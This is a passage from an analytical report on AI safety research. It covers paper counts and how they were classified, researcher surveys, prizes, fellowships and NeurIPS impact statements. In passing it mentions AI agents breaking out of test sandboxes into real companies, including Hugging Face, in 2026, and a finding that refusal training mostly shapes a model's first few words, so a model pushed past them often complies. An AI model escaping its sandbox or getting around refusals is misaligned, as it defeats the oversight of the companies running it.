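Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. For this label it was only 0.46, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 72% of papers. Another statistic, which is better suited to cases where one answer is much more common than the other, was 0.79.

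One of the study's authors then judged 131 labels on which the models disagreed, and agreed with the study's own model on 96 of them. At the screening stage, the author agreed with it on only 12 of 30. In the other 18, the model had let in a paper that didn't belong, an error the stricter second reading was meant to catch. Nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, so any mistakes they shared are still in the count.

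The two counts gave similar results for 2025, 6.1% and 6.4%, but they don't independently confirm each other. Both used DeepSeek models to classify papers from their titles and abstracts alone. The four classes have nearly the same names in both studies, and the lists of safety subfields match almost item for item, including one for the welfare of AI systems. The counts also covered mostly the same papers, since ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS supplied about 61% of the papers in Silva's 2025 figures. If DeepSeek models tend to mislabel other papers as safety research, both totals are too high.

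With Gemma's labels, the share of papers passing the first screen as safety or ethics would have been 12.5% instead of 12.1%, which is some reassurance about the choice of model. But Gemma followed the same written definitions, so we can't use its agreement to judge whether those definitions were sensible.

The estimate depends heavily on what interpretability work counts as safety. Silva counts any that gives general insight into how models represent things or reason, even in toy models. Interpretability and a few papers on monitoring made up 32.5% of the safety papers in 2025. Without them, safety's share that year would have been 4.3% instead of 6.4%. Some interpretability work plainly is safety work, so the right figure is probably between the two, at least on a narrow definition.

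The growth in published safety research is much better established than its level in any given year. A model that mislabelled the same proportion of papers every year could get the level wrong, but it could not make a flat trend look like a thirteenfold rise.

### What a wider definition does

Roytburg and Miller defined safety more broadly, to include robustness and explainability. They searched 102,329 conference papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model check the matches. Silva compared the two methods on papers that both had examined. Of 1,882 papers that the broader method classed as safety, the narrower one classed only 27% as safety, 31% as reliability research, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics. The two methods agreed on 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller classed as ethics, so the disagreement is mostly about safety.

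Roytburg and Miller's 2,874 papers that matched only safety terms make up just 2.8% of their collection, although a wider definition should produce a larger share. One reason is that their data lack ICML and NeurIPS for 2025, when safety papers were most common. They also included workshop papers that appeared in the proceedings, and their keyword search misses any paper that uses words they didn't think of.

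The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), also used keywords. It counts "responsible AI" papers, which cover privacy, fairness and explainability as well as security and safety. It found 1,521 at six conferences in 2025, up 19% in a year. They made up about 8% of accepted papers at the general conferences, a share that HAI describes as flat since 2019. That flat share is hard to reconcile with a steep rise in safety research. Part of the explanation may be that safety's share grew while the shares of other responsible AI subjects fell. The keywords may also have missed newer topics.

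The broadest count comes from ETO, whose definition of safety includes robustness, explainability and bias but leaves out most work on privacy. ETO's staff labelled a set of articles by hand and wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, that roughly reproduced their judgements. They used those rules to train a classifier, then ran it on English-language AI articles from across the scholarly literature. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. Annual output grew 312% over the period, but safety made up only about 2% of AI research.

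ETO has since extended its data to 2024, according to its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. It now counts 11,829 safety articles with American authors, or 21% of all safety articles, which implies about 56,000 in total. By the same method, ETO's figures for all AI research imply about 1.8 million articles, so safety's share is about 3%. ETO also improved its data between the two editions, so the increase from 2% may not be real growth.

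| Count | What it covers | Years | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three conferences | Frontier models and misalignment | 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| Silva | Much the same, at ten venues | 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| Stanford HAI | "Security and safety" keywords, six conferences | 2025 | 641 | About 4% |
| Roytburg and Miller | Adds robustness and explainability, 12 venues | 2020–2025 | 2,874 | 2.8% |
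| ETO | Adds bias too, all English-language AI articles | 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | About 2% |

(The 4% uses Silva's totals for the number of papers at the same six conferences.)

ETO counts by far the most safety papers but reports the smallest share, because its total for AI research includes a huge number of articles that apply AI to other subjects. Medicine alone accounts for roughly a tenth of them, and researchers who train models to read X-rays have little reason to study jailbreaks. The conference counts compare safety with the rest of machine learning research, so they are a better guide to what AI researchers choose to work on. ETO's figure better shows how little safety research accompanies AI's spread into other fields.

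### What the papers study

Understanding models, training them to behave and attacking them account for most of the work in both 2026 counts.

| Subject | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Silva, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28%) | 761 (35%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (20%) | 398 (18%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (13%) | 127 (6%) |
| Red-teaming | 286 (12%) | 422 (19%) |
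| Safeguards | 199 (9%) | 124 (6%) |
| Scalable oversight | 164 (7%) | 113 (5%) |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 55 (2%) | 11 (0.5%) |
| Scheming and deception | 34 (1%) | 14 (0.6%) |
| Control | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| Biological risk | 3 (0.1%) | 1 (under 0.1%) |

The counts differ a lot on robustness and on red-teaming, but together those subjects make up 25% of the papers in each count. The models evidently identified papers about attacks more reliably than they sorted them by type. The fivefold gap on dangerous-capability tests may have other causes. The three-conference count includes 2026, and Silva had an extra category for tests of harm and trustworthiness, with 91 papers.

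The counts also differ for the early years. In the three-conference data, robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, until interpretability overtook it in 2023. In Silva's data, work on understanding models made up 56% of safety papers in 2020 and fell to 33% by 2025, as researchers turned to attacking and constraining chatbots. But Silva's 2020 figure represents only 19 of 34 papers, so labeling a few differently could change which subject ranked first, and the 2020 figures are too uncertain to support a history of the field.

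Control researchers design precautions that would hold even if a model were trying to get around them. Only nine papers on control appeared at three major conferences in eight years, partly because the subject is young. That is still strikingly few, given that companies already depend on such precautions when agents work on company computers.

Few papers at these conferences directly measure the most dangerous abilities. Silva counts 28 papers (1.3%) on control, scheming, dangerous-capability tests and biological risk combined, and concludes that the catastrophes used to justify the field are nearly absent from its research. That conclusion goes too far. The count gives each paper one main subject, so work like Anthropic's classifiers would normally fall under safeguards, even though they are meant to stop people from making chemical and biological weapons. Researchers also have good reason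 not to publish detailed results on biological risk.

Silva is mainly interested in which people the safety papers leave out. Only 11% of them mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. This is partly because work on social bias is usually classed as ethics under the definitions used. Silva therefore also looked at the wording of 254 papers on race, whether they were classed as safety or ethics, and found that only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Some of the others were about harm done by safety measures, such as toxicity filters that work badly for speakers of African American English. Engineers who read only the safety literature could easily miss such faults in their own filters.

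### Benchmarks and real use

Of the safety papers in Silva's count, 93.8% rely on automated metrics, meaning scores that a program calculates, such as the share of attacks that succeed. Other kinds of evidence are far less common:

| Evidence or method | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| A model's internal activity | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks | 21.4% | 3.5% |
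| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

About 17 safety papers in six years included evidence from a system in use, and there were about nine audits. The true numbers are probably a little higher, since an abstract may not mention everything in a paper.

Automated metrics are popular because they cost little to run, other researchers can repeat them, and reviewers know how to compare them. They work well for many questions, such as whether a new classifier refuses fewer harmless requests than the old one. But a benchmark contains only problems that somebody has already thought of. OpenAI's staff saw agents on the internet weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and let the tests continue, and no attack success rate would have predicted that decision. To find such problems, researchers would have to study how companies run their models,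 which usually requires a company's permission.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five leading companies and six American universities. They classed 1,178 as safety and reliability research, using keywords and then a language model. If a quarter of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for a quarter of the paper. Counted this way, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

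Company research was increasingly about alignment and testing before release. Strauss and colleagues searched all the papers for high-stakes topics that matter once people are using a system, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with any of them. The companies produced the equivalent of eight papers on misinformation, compared with 53 from the universities.

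Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives. A company that publishes evidence of harm from its own product may help someone sue it. They want companies to give outside researchers controlled access to records of how people use deployed systems, with legal protection for companies that take part. That would work better than urging companies to publish more, because it wouldn't depend on their willingness to publish findings that make them look bad.

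The evidence for a gap between companies and universities is weaker than the evidence that both neglect the subject. The gap is only two percentage points, and the search terms were narrow. For medicine, they were little more than "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so a paper about doctors and patients might not have counted. Alignment papers were also classed as pre-deployment by definition, so a paper on sycophancy could be classed that way even if user complaints had prompted it.

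### Who writes safety papers

The three-conference count also included a full-text search of safety papers for links to a list of organisations, training programmes and funders known for safety work. The search found such links for five of the nine papers from 2019 and for 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text could be retrieved. It is estimated to have missed about a tenth of the affiliations, which would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17%.

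Established safety groups now publish many more papers, but most of the growth has come from elsewhere. Some of the other researchers may have seen that chatbots were important and had interesting faults. Others may have noticed that a jailbreak paper needs little computing power and has a result that reviewers can easily understand. Safety has become an ordinary subject for machine-learning researchers, which it wasn't in 2019.

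Among the tracked groups, MATS, a fellowship programme that trains newcomers in safety research, led the most papers, with 48. The research institute Mila in Montreal led 46 and Google DeepMind 42, though the compilers attributed papers to Mila more generously than to companies. Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 papers, the most of any tracked group, followed by OpenAI with 74 and Anthropic with 51. Authors thanked Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, in 120 papers, and the next most frequently thanked, the Long-Term Future Fund, in ten. A change of priorities at Open Philanthropy could therefore badly damage the part of the field that depends on charity, though most people who write safety papers now seem to have other sources of money.

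Universities publish the most safety articles under ETO's broader definition. Carnegie Mellon published 646 from 2019 to 2024 and Tsinghua University in Beijing published 588, compared with 326 for Microsoft. American authors contributed to 21% of safety articles and Chinese authors to 12%, but China's output grew 365% over the period while America's grew 66%. Safety made up about 4.5% of America's AI articles and 1.5% of China's. ETO's data leave out articles published only in Chinese, so the comparison may be unfair to China.

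Stanford HAI reports that in 2025 China overtook the United States in the number of responsible AI papers at six conferences. China's count rose from 322 in 2024 to 812, while the American count fell from 788 to 394. China's rise fits its growing lead in AI research generally, but American output probably didn't halve in one year while the conferences were expanding. A change in how the papers were matched to countries may explain part of the reversal.

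### Do more papers mean more safety?

The conference counts leave out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, where a large part of safety research appears. Most of what outsiders know about the break-ins of 2026 comes from the companies' own reports and METR's investigation, none of which is a conference paper. Even ETO, which counts much more broadly, misses work that a company keeps to itself. Strauss and colleagues also found signs that companies' publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be holding back results for competitive reasons.

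These omissions mean the counts understate how much safety work people do. They could still overstate safety's share of all research, because companies are even less willing to publish capability research.

The gap between the number of safety papers and other papers can also widen while safety's share rises. Between 2020 and 2025, the yearly number of safety papers at the three conferences grew by 718, while the number of other papers grew by about 7,900. Not all of the other papers were capability research, but if safety has to keep up with everything researchers are learning to build, the number of new problems matters as well as the percentage of papers about safety.

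Safety papers also differ in how much they contribute. A count of safety research would include all 12 published defences that Nasr and colleagues broke in 2025, though most of them stopped hardly any attacks once the attacker adapted. Citations aren't a reliable measure of contribution either. The average safety article in ETO's data has 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general, but researchers may cite a defence many times because they keep breaking it.

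Paper counts are also becoming a worse measure of effort, because AI agents can now run experiments and write up the results. At one interpretability workshop in 2026, submissions more than doubled in seven months, and the organisers thought a noticeable share looked like careless AI-written work. Peer review should keep most such papers out of the main conferences, but reviewers have limited time and find it hard to reject a competent paper on an unimportant question.

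The three-conference count sensibly suggests from its figures that, with so many researchers now entering the field on their own, funders should worry less about increasing the number of papers and more about their quality and relevance to serious risks. Control research would be an obvious place to start, since nine good papers would double what these conferences have published on it.

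## How have AI researchers valued safety work?

More researchers now write safety papers, but that doesn't show what their colleagues think of the work. In surveys, most researchers say it deserves more attention, but they can say so without giving anything up. Hiring is stronger evidence that researchers value the work, because a university department that hires a safety researcher has one fewer job for somebody else.

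### Recent surveys

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in the newest survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This doesn't show how much they value safety research, because a researcher can want a slowdown and still think little of safety work.

A much larger survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), seems to suggest the opposite. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London wrote to 99,516 AI preprint authors and analysed 4,260 replies. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse and 8.8% for misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues call this a corrective to the AI safety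 field's focus on long-term, speculative risks.

The question doesn't fully support that conclusion. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 10% might still name misinformation because it is already happening. The result also depends on which answers count as safety concerns. Adding answers about alignment and control, superintelligence, human disempowerment and unspecified safety fears raises the 3.4% to as much as 12%. The broad definition of safety would also include answers about bias and unreliable performance. The paper reports no question about how much priority safety research should get.

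About 87% of respondents also thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects. But these answers date from two years before AI agents broke into real companies during tests, so they are a poor guide to current opinion.

A smaller survey of 111 AI experts, published in early 2025, asked directly about catastrophic risks, and 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Yet only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely to read them.

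### Surveys about priority

The longest record of researchers' views comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI. Since 2016 it has asked researchers who published conference papers how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with how much it does now. In 2016, 49% answered "more" or "much more", and in 2022, 69% did, according to *2022 AI expert survey results*. DailyAI reports about 70% for 2023. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) found in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that 68% of respondents wanted more priority for safety, "broadly defined".

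| Survey year | Sample | Replies | Response rate | Wanted more priority for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 352 | 21% | 49% |
| 2019 (Zhang and colleagues) | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 524 | 17% | 68% |
| 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 738 | 17% | 69% |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 | 15% | About 70% |

AI Impacts finished its 2022 survey a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The main change in researchers' stated views therefore came before chatbots made AI risk a popular subject, and those views hardly changed in the year after.

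These figures are weaker evidence of concern about catastrophe than people sometimes assume. AI Impacts defined safety research as work aimed mainly at minimising AI's risks rather than improving its capabilities. Its examples included making models easier to interpret, proving software correct, and work on policy and existential risk. A researcher who wanted only better-tested software could therefore truthfully answer "more". Respondents were also comparing against current effort, so those who believed society spends almost nothing on safety could want more of it without wanting very much.

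Nearly half of researchers in the 2016 survey wanted more safety research in general, but fewer favored prioritizing a specific safety problem. AI Impacts described to them an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that a highly advanced system could be dangerous if its designers gave it the wrong goal. About 39% called this an important problem or one of the most important in the field. But 63% said that working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and about 8% said it was more valuable.

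By 2023, 54% of respondents called the problem very important or among the most important, but respondents didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on than other problems. Of all the survey questions, the one about relative value comes closest to measuring status, because researchers had to compare safety with the rest of their field to answer it.

### Who doesn't reply

AI Impacts sent a survey to about 20,000 researchers in 2023, and most didn't answer. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, the main American society for AI researchers, read the questions and declined. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions take an "AI-doomer" perspective. But he had signed a 2015 open letter calling for more safety work. A survey that puts off people like him will miss researchers who support practical safety work but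 dislike talk of extinction.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers part of the criticism. The group asked about outcomes like extinction in four ways, and the median answer was a 5% chance for three of them and 10% for the other. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report in the published paper that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The exact wording of the questions therefore doesn't seem to have changed the answers much, though it could have a large effect on whether people respond at all.

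If 70% of the 15% who replied wanted safety to have more priority, but only half of the others did, the true share would be 0.15 × 70% + 0.85 × 50% = 53%. If only 30% of the others did, it would be 36%, less than a majority. The rise since 2016 is more reliable than any single figure, provided that the same sorts of people didn't reply each time.

This weakness is worse in the London survey. Its stated response rate of 7.6% matches the number of people who started the questionnaire, but the analysis used answers from only 4.3% of those invited. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in such questions are unlikely to be typical.

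### From dismissal to alarm

About fifteen years ago, many academics avoided the subject of AI safety. In 2009 a panel of researchers convened by Eric Horvitz, then president of AAAI, reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of AI on a large scale. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic AI researcher, traces this caution to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation because researchers had promised too much. Academics learned to value rigorous results and distrust predictions, so they were wary of warnings about superintelligence, which sounded much like promises to build it.

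An open letter published in January 2015 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, helped to make AI safety respectable. It called for research to keep increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial". Stuart Russell signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Signatories were endorsing more research of a familiar kind, and did not have to believe that a catastrophe was approaching.

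Many researchers remained unpersuaded. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, said that year that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked AAAI's fellows when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, 92.5% said it was more than 25 years away or would never come, a view that made it reasonable to leave the problem for later.

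In March 2023, Bengio and Russell signed a second letter from the institute, which asked laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months. Hinton left Google in May to speak freely about AI's dangers. Later that month, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but LeCun did not.

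By 2026, some of the people in charge of building AI systems were publicly raising concerns. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from July 2026, has 1,171 signatures from employees of frontier companies, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines. Schulman wrote that he signed partly to help establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. He also wants them to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

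In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes his statement that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and leads alignment stress-testing there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), he also said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

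The people who resign and write letters are those who feel strongly, so these statements don't show what a typical employee thinks. Even if all the signatories of the July letter worked at the four companies in Olson's headcount, they would be only about a tenth of the staff. The seniority of some signatories is more informative, because a junior researcher at OpenAI now risks little by admitting to worries about runaway AI when the chief scientist has signed a public letter about them.

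Universities have changed too, though perhaps more in what people say than in what they do. According to the essay on self-improvement, AI researchers can now name almost no task that they are sure AI won't manage soon. Some expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task before long but "otherwise seem to live their lives as before".

### The sceptics' reasons

In 2015, Andrew Ng compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His argument was about timing, and it was fair then. Nobody can usefully test a defence against a system whose design is unknown, and early speculation about such systems produced few results that anyone could check. But the argument stopped applying once the systems existed, and after agents had broken into Hugging Face, containing them was an ordinary engineering problem.

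LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a related case in May 2024, after Jan Leike left OpenAI and warned that researchers urgently needed to learn how to control systems much smarter than people. LeCun replied that nobody yet had even a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. He compared the warning to someone in 1925 demanding safety rules for passenger jets. In his view, engineers make a machine safe by building it and refining its design.

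LeCun is right that much practical safety work needs a working system. Anthropic could not have trained its classifiers without a chatbot to protect and people to attack it. But more capable systems don't reliably become safer by themselves. In the benchmark study by Ren and colleagues, stronger models avoided more misconceptions, as LeCun's argument would suggest, but were also more sycophantic and had more knowledge useful for making biological weapons. The aviation example is also awkward for his argument, because jets became safe after many people made safety their main job.

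Other sceptics thought the warnings were about the wrong harms. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major had written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models. When the 2023 pause letter appeared, they replied that it focused on hypothetical risks and ignored harm that AI companies were already doing. They pointed to worker exploitation, the mass taking of data, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted regulation to make companies disclose how they build their systems and take responsibility for the results.

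They objected to one account of what matters most, and their objection does not support the view that researchers should simply keep improving capabilities. The London survey suggests that many AI researchers would rank the dangers in a similar order. Researchers also hold both sets of worries more often than the dispute implies. More than half of the respondents in Grace's survey thought that AI's effects on misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality each deserved substantial or extreme concern, and many of the same people thought there was a real chance of extinction.

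### What influential papers praised

For a long time, the field's most admired work contained little about any kind of harm. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues studied 100 highly cited papers from ICML and NeurIPS, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. They read the papers sentence by sentence and marked the reasons authors gave for their projects and the qualities they praised in them. They also recorded whether each paper connected its project to a social need and whether it mentioned possible harm.

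"The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research" identified 59 values in 100 papers. The most common were performance, generalisation (working well on new data), quantitative evidence, efficiency, building on past work and novelty. Only 15 of the papers linked their project to a social need, and one discussed its project's possible negative effects.

This is good evidence of what authors thought they had to say to impress other researchers. It is weaker evidence that they didn't care about harm, because there is little to say about harm in a paper proving that one algorithm converges faster than another. Papers with methods that other people can reuse also tend to be cited more. The newest of these papers date from 2019, when the main conferences accepted hardly any safety papers, so the result describes a field that has since changed a good deal.

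### Prizes and citations

Major AI conferences have given awards to some safety work. In 2018, ICML gave one of its two best paper awards to Athalye, Carlini and Wagner for their attacks on published defences against adversarial examples. The other went to a paper showing that rules meant to make lending fairer can leave the people they are meant to help worse off. In 2024, ICLR named the Szegedy group's 2013 paper on adversarial examples runner-up for its first Test of Time award, which recognises papers that have remained influential for a decade.

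More recent prizes have gone to research on language models. One of ICML's ten best papers in 2024, by Akbir Khan and colleagues, tested whether debate can help people check an AI system that knows more than they do. Two models argued for different answers to questions about a text that the judge couldn't read. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. In 2025, one of ICLR's three outstanding papers, by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, showed that refusal training mostly changes the first few words of a model's answer. If an attacker can get the model past those words, it will often comply.

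These examples are hand-picked, and a fair test would compare safety's share of all prizes with its share of papers. With only three or ten winners in a year, one committee's taste could decide the outcome. Still, it is hard to argue that the leading conferences don't reward safety research. The average safety article in ETO's data also has more citations than the average AI article.

Award juries have most readily rewarded safety work that resembles other machine learning research. The papers they rewarded all have a clear experiment or a proof, and other researchers can build on the results. A paper about why a company's staff ignored an alert might be useful, but it would have neither a clear experiment nor a proof.

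### The queue for fellowships

Many young researchers value safety work enough to apply for fellowships in it. These fellowships, now the usual way into the field, are short paid programmes in which a newcomer works on a project with an experienced mentor. A review from April 2026 projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete one that year. Many of the programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

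A 3% acceptance rate exaggerates the odds against any one person, because the same person can apply to several programmes. If programmes with a total of 2,000 places accept 3% of applications, they receive about 67,000. But if each applicant tries ten programmes, there are only about 6,700 applicants, and up to 30% of them will get a place. Even so, thousands of people are competing to enter a field that had about 600 full-time technical posts in 2025.

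MATS, the programme whose fellows lead many conference papers, grew from 98 fellows and 57 mentors in summer 2025 to about 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026. That summer, fellows received a $15,000 stipend for 12 weeks, plus housing and $12,000 for compute. MATS says that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security.

Its mentors offer projects in subjects including interpretability, control, evaluations, governance and cybersecurity, and the autumn 2026 programme added biosecurity. Mentors and funders seem to be encouraging work on control and biological risk, which the conferences have hardly begun to publish.

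Anthropic's fellowship began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. Over 80% of the first group produced papers, and more than 40% then took full-time jobs at the company, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*. These hires show that safety research can now lead to a job at a famous AI company. Applications are therefore an imperfect sign of respect for safety work, because some applicants may mainly want such a job.

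Experienced safety researchers are much scarcer than applicants. Several programmes fill fewer places than they have, and organisations prefer to hire researchers who can work without much supervision. Very few people were doing this work ten years ago, so hardly anyone has ten years' experience of it. That explains the shortage more simply than the idea that established scientists still look down on the subject. Some of the most senior researchers have publicly supported it. The steering committee for the Singapore Consensus, as Casper and Mindermann list it, includes Russell and two Turing Award winners, Bengio and Andrew Yao.

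### Where safety work still has low status

Safety research on jailbreaks, alignment training and interpretability no longer has the low status people used to complain about. A doctoral student can publish it at the main conferences, win a prize for it and find a job afterwards.

The complaint is harder to dismiss when it comes to money. Charitable funding has become plentiful. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, expected to direct about $1 billion from its main donor to AI grants in 2026, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. But that reflects the priorities of a few rich donors more than those of AI researchers. Companies still reserve most of their compute for work other than safety, and the largest pay offers have gone to people who can build stronger models. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta, which was assembling a team to build superintelligence,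 had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

It is harder to judge how universities value safety work. Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as a doctoral student, later became a professor at Berkeley, so an early interest in safety didn't rule out a good academic job. But a few successful careers can't show whether hiring committees treat safety researchers and equally qualified capability researchers alike. Committees that count main-track papers will probably favor a specialist in jailbreaks over a specialist in incident reporting.

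Safety work that doesn't produce a research paper has the least prestige. It includes checking that a sandbox is closed, reading the alerts that monitors send to a human reviewer, and deciding at night whether to stop a test. The failures of 2026 came largely from mistakes in this kind of work. An engineer could have prevented four break-ins by checking Anthropic's sandboxes properly.

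## Do impact statements and ethics review change research?

In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring every submission to include a broader impact statement, a passage describing the possible social consequences of the research. It also recruited ethics reviewers to look at papers that raised concerns. Before then, influential papers had seldom discussed harm. Birhane and colleagues read 100 of them and found only one that did.

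A rule like this could change what authors write, what they think about or which research they do. Nearly all the evidence is about what they write, but the effect on research matters most, because a paragraph at the end of a paper doesn't make the method in it safer.

### What authors wrote in 2020

The organisers wanted researchers to consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as the benefits of their work (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021, *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*). The statement didn't count towards the page limit, and researchers with very theoretical papers could write that it was not applicable.

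The instructions were short and a little contradictory. NeurIPS told authors it wouldn't reject a paper solely because of its impact statement, but the call for papers warned that it might reject one on ethical grounds. Nanayakkara and colleagues thought this left authors unsure whether the statement affected their chances of acceptance (*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, 2021).

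In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, and the shortest were just "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper and covered misuse, fairness and energy use. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on these subjects, and most university groups couldn't afford such staff.

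About 10% of papers opted out. Ashurst and colleagues treated any statement over 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter ones to decide. They found 74 of those ambiguous, so the rate could be anywhere from 7% to 11%. It varied much more by subject:

| Main subject | Average length | Opted out |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 117 words | 25% |
| Optimization | 118 words | 24% |
| Applications | 203 words | 2% |
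| Social aspects of machine learning | 211 words | 1% |

Three quarters of the theory papers included a statement even though NeurIPS had told their authors they could skip it.

Nanayakkara and colleagues sorted the consequences that authors named in a sample of 300 impact statements. Bias came up in 24%, robustness and reliability in 21%, and privacy in 19%. The environment and interpretability each came up in 10%, and effects on jobs in 6%. Some authors left out harms or said there weren't any. Ashurst and colleagues counted words and found a similar slant, with synonyms of "positive" appearing 4.6 times per statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. They call this measure crude because an author can praise a method without using any listed word, for example by saying that hospitals could use it.

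Most of these concerns belong to AI ethics or ordinary reliability. Across all 1,898 statements, the word "safety" appeared 202 times, half as often as "privacy".

### What authors thought of the rule

Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 people online, 37 of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS that year. Most of the 37 wrote the broader impact statement without outside help and spent less than two hours on it. More than three quarters believed reviewers had ignored it.

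If the statement for each of the roughly 9,000 submissions took an hour to write, together they would have taken about five years of one person's full-time work. That isn't much for a field of this size, and it is reasonable if somebody benefits.

Some respondents saw value in the impact statement requirement, and one said it "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research". Others found it a burden or a joke, and one wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Respondents were split on whether "broader impact" was the right framing, with 44% in favour and 56% against. When asked what would have helped, 92% wanted examples of good statements.

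This survey is the most direct evidence on whether the rule changed what authors thought about, but the evidence is weak. Respondents chose to take part, and nobody had asked them beforehand how much they already thought about harm. An author who spent 40 minutes on a statement may have learned something or just written down what the group already knew.

### Ethics review

The ethics review had more power than the impact statements. Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021) quotes NeurIPS's account of the review's first year. Technical reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns, and the 13 flagged papers that also had strong technical reviews went to a pool of 22 ethics reviewers. NeurIPS rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven on conditions such as removing a problematic dataset or discussing the risks more clearly.

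In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) write that NeurIPS couldn't reject papers solely on ethical grounds until 2021. The four earlier rejections on ethical grounds contradict this. The mistake probably comes from NeurIPS's promise not to reject a paper over its impact statement alone.

In 2021 NeurIPS made its ethics review larger and gentler. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Samy Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes the review as "educational, not prohibitive". Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, and this time the ethics reviewers looked at flagged papers regardless of technical merit. The chairs rejected one paper over ethical problems that its authors couldn't have fixed in time. They accepted eight conditionally, and all eight were eventually published.

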